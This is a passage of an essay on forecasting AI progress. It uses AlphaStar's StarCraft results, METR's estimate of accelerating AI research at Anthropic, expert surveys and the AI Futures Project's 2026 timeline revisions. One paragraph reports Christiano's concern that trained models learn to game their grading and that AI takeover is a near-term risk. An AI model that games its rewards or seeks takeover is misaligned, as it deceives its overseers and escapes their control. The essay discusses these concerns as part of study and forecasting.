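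Doubling the share of tasks that agents finish doesn't double the speed of research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity.

METR tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

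Readers can check only part of this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate comes from a well-informed outside group, but it is far harder to scrutinize than AlphaStar's ratings, which came with a published method and public replays.

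AlphaStar's history also helps explain a disagreement about the Anthropic data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and no other change of pace. When unreleased models are included, progress appears to speed up over the same period. Similarly, StarCraft players saw a single jump in AlphaStar's ability, while DeepMind saw it improve steeply from day to day.

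Faster research now doesn't settle whether the loop will keep strengthening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages and judges how the new evidence affects each:

1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power counts against the view that a shortage of computing holds everything back. A shortage could still appear later, when researchers have more ideas than machines to test them on.
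3. **More effort produces better AI.** The evidence here is only slightly stronger than before, because progress from reinforcement learning came more easily than expected.

Davidson concludes that whether progress accelerates after full automation "could go either way". Even without that acceleration, he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks society could not handle. In the toy example's terms, the recent data give some information about f but much less about h, since nobody knows how quickly the remaining improvements will get harder to find.

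### Smooth progress can still be fast

So far, general-purpose AI has followed Christiano's picture more closely than Yudkowsky's. Weak coding assistants came before strong ones, and AI is speeding up AI research while people still direct it. But this is a weak test of Yudkowsky's view, because his confident claims concern what happens after AI passes some threshold, and he allowed for a few strange years of partly capable systems before then. Christiano complained in 2021 that surprises a view like this never predicted can't count in its favor. That objection is still fair, but smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a threshold ahead.

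The two positions are also closer than their names suggest. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 to 4% he gave as the current rate. In late 2021 he still put the chance of a takeoff too fast to meet this definition at about 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario at 10 to 20%.

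The doublings he expects would also be over very quickly. If the first doubling after AI takes over research takes six months, the next three months, and each one after that half as long as the last, they all fit within a year. A graph of capability would have no gaps, but people trying to write laws or test safety measures would have very little time between one level of AI and the next.

METR's time horizons give a less speculative example. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes eight doublings. Those would take more than four and a half years at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and about two and a half at the 2026 pace. These are extrapolations, and very long tasks may need judgement that models still lack. But progress would be gradual at either pace, and at the faster one all eight doublings would take less time than many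 governments need to pass and apply a major law.

Christiano considers AI dangerous even if progress is gradual. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That danger doesn't require a sudden leap like AlphaStar's. In 2021 he described it as almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff, except that a faster takeoff would make it more important to prepare in advance.

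## How well the result was predicted, and what that says about forecasting AI

AlphaStar is a useful test of AI forecasting because several people had predicted when a result like it would come. Most expected it within a few years, and it came somewhat earlier. Their predictions were far better than any made by extending the record of earlier StarCraft programs. Forecasts of general-purpose AI have since been wrong mainly for a different reason: forecasters misjudged the speed of a trend they already knew about, or did not see it speed up.

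### The 2016 survey of researchers

The best-documented forecast comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 replied, but each saw only a few milestones, and just 24 gave a forecast for StarCraft. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of success within six years, by about mid-2022.

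The table in the published paper cuts the StarCraft question off halfway, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives it in full. AI had to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar met neither condition, because it worked from a list of units instead of a picture and its ladder ratings were below even TLO's.

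Korzekwa gathered from people who knew more about machine learning that reading the screen was achievable, but nobody seems to have fully achieved it. The question is therefore still open, and it may never get a clear answer. The researchers were forecasting when the milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, so if the laboratories lose interest, there is no evidence either way. One person who scored the survey in 2023 first counted StarCraft as achieved, then reversed the decision.

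The forecast can still be compared with the easier feat that AlphaStar achieved. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their median answers were two, five and ten years. AlphaStar beat TLO two and a half years after the survey and reached Grandmaster after nearly three and a half. A straight line between the first two median answers gives about a 17% chance of success by the time of the TLO win and 29% by the time AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. Success at those odds would be only mildly surprising. The researchers would presumably have given the easier feat a higher chance, so they had even less reason to be surprised by it.

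*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up study, shows how unsure the researchers were. In the calculation that matches the six-year median, the middle half of the combined forecast runs from September 2018 to early 2033. Answers also varied with how the question was asked. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates gave a 70% chance of success within ten years, compared with 90% for the others. Only about a dozen people answered each version, so either figure could easily have been different.

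### Forecasters, players and insiders

AlphaStar did settle the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, which was about StarCraft II. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, and 258 people answered this question. Their median forecast was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. Metaculus dated the event to DeepMind's broadcast on 24 January 2019, about six and a half months before the median and five days before the start of the middle range.

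Some of that accuracy may come from late information. The public knew about the broadcast a few days ahead, as PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2* shows, and some users may have changed their forecasts then. The final figures don't show what people expected in 2017.

Players and developers were less precise:

| Date | Who | Expectation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
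| November 2016 | Vinyals | DeepMind was still a long way from challenging a professional | Win over TLO 25 months later |
| Autumn 2017 | Song Byung-gu | People might lose in less than three to four years if big companies put more staff on it | Win over TLO just over a year later |
| March 2018 | Vinyals | Could not predict whether the program would beat the very best | Win over TLO nine months later, but no proof that it could beat the very best |
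| 3 November 2018 | Vinyals | Still a bit early for a match that day | Win over TLO 39 days later |
| Late 2018 | Churchill | Tournament bots were not even close to top professionals | True of those bots, but AlphaStar was not one of them |

Song's forecast, which Lee reported after the Sejong matches, is the most useful because Song said what it depended on. He thought the bots he had just beaten were weak partly because so few companies were investing in the problem. Kim Kyung-joong, who led the MJBot team, gave no date, but he said his bot was weak because it followed scripts, whereas AlphaGo had learned for itself. DeepMind was already supplying both the investment and the learning that the two men said the bots of 2017 lacked.

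Lim Yo-hwan, perhaps the most famous Brood War champion, reportedly thought that AlphaGo would not beat humans at StarCraft. A prediction like that needs a date to be scored properly.

Vinyals knew more than any outsider, and he was unsure too. In March 2018 he told Groot that he considered the approach very scalable but didn't know whether it would beat the best players. His caution on 3 November may also have been sincere, because the agents that beat TLO did not exist yet. DeepMind's training chart places that win around day nine, so the training run must have begun in early December.

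### Asking people afterwards

In early 2019, soon after the announcement, Korzekwa asked his Facebook friends, his colleagues and members of an online group whether they had expected a program this strong by then. He got 20 usable replies, five from people affiliated with AI Impacts. One person had expected it sooner, eight around that time and seven later, while four had no expectation. When he weighted the replies by expertise, the average expected date was nine months after the announcement.

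This is weak evidence of what people had expected. The sample was tiny and was mostly people Korzekwa knew. They also answered after hearing the result, and people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Korzekwa thinks he worded the forecasting questions too loosely to infer much from the answers. Jon Dodge, the Oregon State researcher, was more surprised, and told Scientific American that he had not expected such strong play for perhaps "another couple of years".

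Korzekwa also asked his respondents when a program would play clearly better than the best humans using only the screen image, at human speed. The median answer was two years, and the weighted average was a little under four. Both dates passed without a public demonstration of such a program. The respondents were therefore too optimistic on this question, although they had expected AlphaStar's result slightly later than it came.

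Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019), had a similar outcome. It opened two weeks after AlphaStar's informal games against Serral, and no later win had settled it when it closed in November 2023. AI in general had advanced greatly in those four years, but DeepMind had stopped working on StarCraft and no company of its size had continued the work.

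### Why a break in the record was only a mild surprise

Estimates based on ratings put AlphaStar ten to fifty years ahead of the trend in StarCraft programs. Yet informed people had expected such a program only months or a few years later than it appeared. Both can be true because a discontinuity is a departure from past performance, which need not surprise people who expect the trend to break.

The researchers of 2016 did expect a break from the trend. If the best program then was already as strong as TStarBot2 was in 2018, at about 3,070 points, reaching even TLO's level within six years would have required gains of about 540 points a year. StarCraft bots had probably been gaining between 60 and 200 points a year. The median forecast therefore required progress several times faster than the record showed, and it was wrong mainly about the date of the break, by a few years.

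News about who is working on a problem can change a forecast even if no program has improved. Take an invented forecaster in 2015 who sees a 30% chance that a leading laboratory will make a serious attempt at StarCraft. She thinks such an attempt would have a 40% chance of beating a professional by 2019, and that without one the chance is 1%. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 13%

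Then DeepMind announces its project. Her forecast rises to 40% because the attempt is now certain, even though no StarCraft bot has improved.

### What outsiders could see

AlphaGo was the clearest public signal, because it had shown that DeepMind could overtake the best professionals within a few years in a game where programs had been well below them. Vinyals announced the StarCraft project in November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2017, OpenAI's program for one-on-one Dota 2 beat top players after about two weeks of training against itself, and some StarCraft fans argued at the time that the same approach would work in their game.

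Outsiders could also see that computing power and game data were accumulating. The computing power behind the largest AI projects was growing severalfold every two years. PC Gamer reports that the tools released in 2017 came with 65,000 recorded matches, and that Blizzard planned to add another half million a month. Those recordings turned out to matter more than almost any other part of AlphaStar's design, though few people could have known that beforehand.

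None of these signals was conclusive. Facebook was also a rich company with excellent researchers, and its first StarCraft bot came sixth.

The most informative evidence was private. Outsiders could not see the training curve, and DeepMind kept AlphaStar's wins secret for about six weeks. It had also kept AlphaGo's October 2015 victory over Fan Hui secret until January 2016.

The results DeepMind showed in November 2018 gave little hint of how strong AlphaStar would be. According to PC Gamer, the agent had at one stage learned to attack immediately with its workers, which beat the "Insane" built-in opponent half the time. After training on human replays, it played more normally and could defend against some early attacks. Two months earlier, Tencent's bots had beaten the hardest built-in opponent in most of their games. Someone comparing only published results would have had no reason to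 put DeepMind ahead.

### What to track besides past scores

A forecaster should therefore first ask who is working on the problem, how many people they have and how much computing power they can use. Past scores are a good guide only while those things change slowly.

Angry Birds, a puzzle game in which players launch birds at towers of blocks, shows that when AI masters a game can depend more on effort than on difficulty. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to beat the best players within about three years, half the time they expected for StarCraft. In the 2019 follow-up survey, the median date was about two years later. Metaculus later had an open question on the same feat, with a median forecast of May 2026. The researchers may well have been right that a leading laboratory could have done it, but none seems to have tried very hard.

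Forecasters also benefit from asking whether a learning system can get started on a task at all. DeepMind's agents could not in 2017, and imitation later got them past that point. That change was more useful to a forecaster than another hundred rating points for a scripted bot, even when the bot was still the stronger player.

Finally, the latest published result sets only a lower limit on the strength of a developer's best system. This matters more when progress is fast. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast about a field that improves by 100 points a year. AlphaStar was gaining more than that in a day, so a result six weeks old could be almost useless as a guide to its current strength.

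### Recent forecasts

AlphaStar's announcement does not seem to have changed researchers' views about AI as a whole. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The comparable date from 2016 was 2058. Forecasts for particular tasks moved in both directions, with the median date for telephone banking, for example, moving from 2022 to 2025 and the one for transcribing speech from 2026 to 2024.

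The 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate over the first few years. By one count, AI had publicly reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the median forecasts implied about nine. The longer-range forecasts look much less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in nine years.

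A forecast that is good for a few years and poor after that often has the wrong growth rate. Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to double every 5.5 months, but it doubles every four. The true level is 1.8 times the forecast after one year and 3.1 times after two. If ability instead jumps unexpectedly to 1.8 times the forecast and then grows at the expected rate, it is still 1.8 times the forecast a year later. In that case, the forecaster has to correct the level once but can keep the growth rate.

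Most recent forecasting errors seem to be about how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. In March 2025, Todd himself correctly predicted which methods would keep driving progress, but his figures for a continued trend were too low.

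The same seems true of Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological processes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the difficult, speculative parts of the forecast have held up well, but that its median date of 2053 now looks far too late. A revision that allowed for AI improving itself moved the date only to 2043, and self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. The error therefore most likely came from the assumed rates at which computing power would grow and methods would improve.

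### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published its forecasts in enough detail to trace its errors. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had been slower than forecast, at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

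By April they were forecasting earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) discuss an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

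A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. At the start of 2026, late 2029 was about 47 months away, or 8.5 doublings at the old pace. At four months each, those doublings take 34 months, which brings the date forward to late 2028. Cutting the required task length to a third removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The group's model is more complicated but gives a similar answer. About two thirds of the revision came from the faster doubling rate, and none of it required a jump.

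In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), moved the dates only slightly. By then the group had found a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The group was uneasy about relying on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

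The largest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

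Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. From it, they calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. By that standard, the news surprised them much more than AlphaStar surprised the forecasters on Metaculus.

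This miss involved both a poor estimate of the rate and a change in it, and much of the evidence was private. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff before publishing its estimate. Outsiders therefore learned the size of the change about a year after it began, whereas AlphaStar's wins stayed secret for only six weeks.

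The wider press soon covered the prospect of superintelligent AI. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts' view that it may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasters read the same reports and often each other's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A faster rate of progress explains much of the November revision, even without further acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, they still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. That result depends heavily on the pace being real and lasting. Critics of their earlier forecasts had argued that progress was only temporarily fast, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a very low base and could not keep multiplying its budget. METR's estimate also depends heavily on how it judges the difficulty of the test questions. 凤凰网 reports that the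 speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration, and Lifland's group would probably have to move its dates back again.
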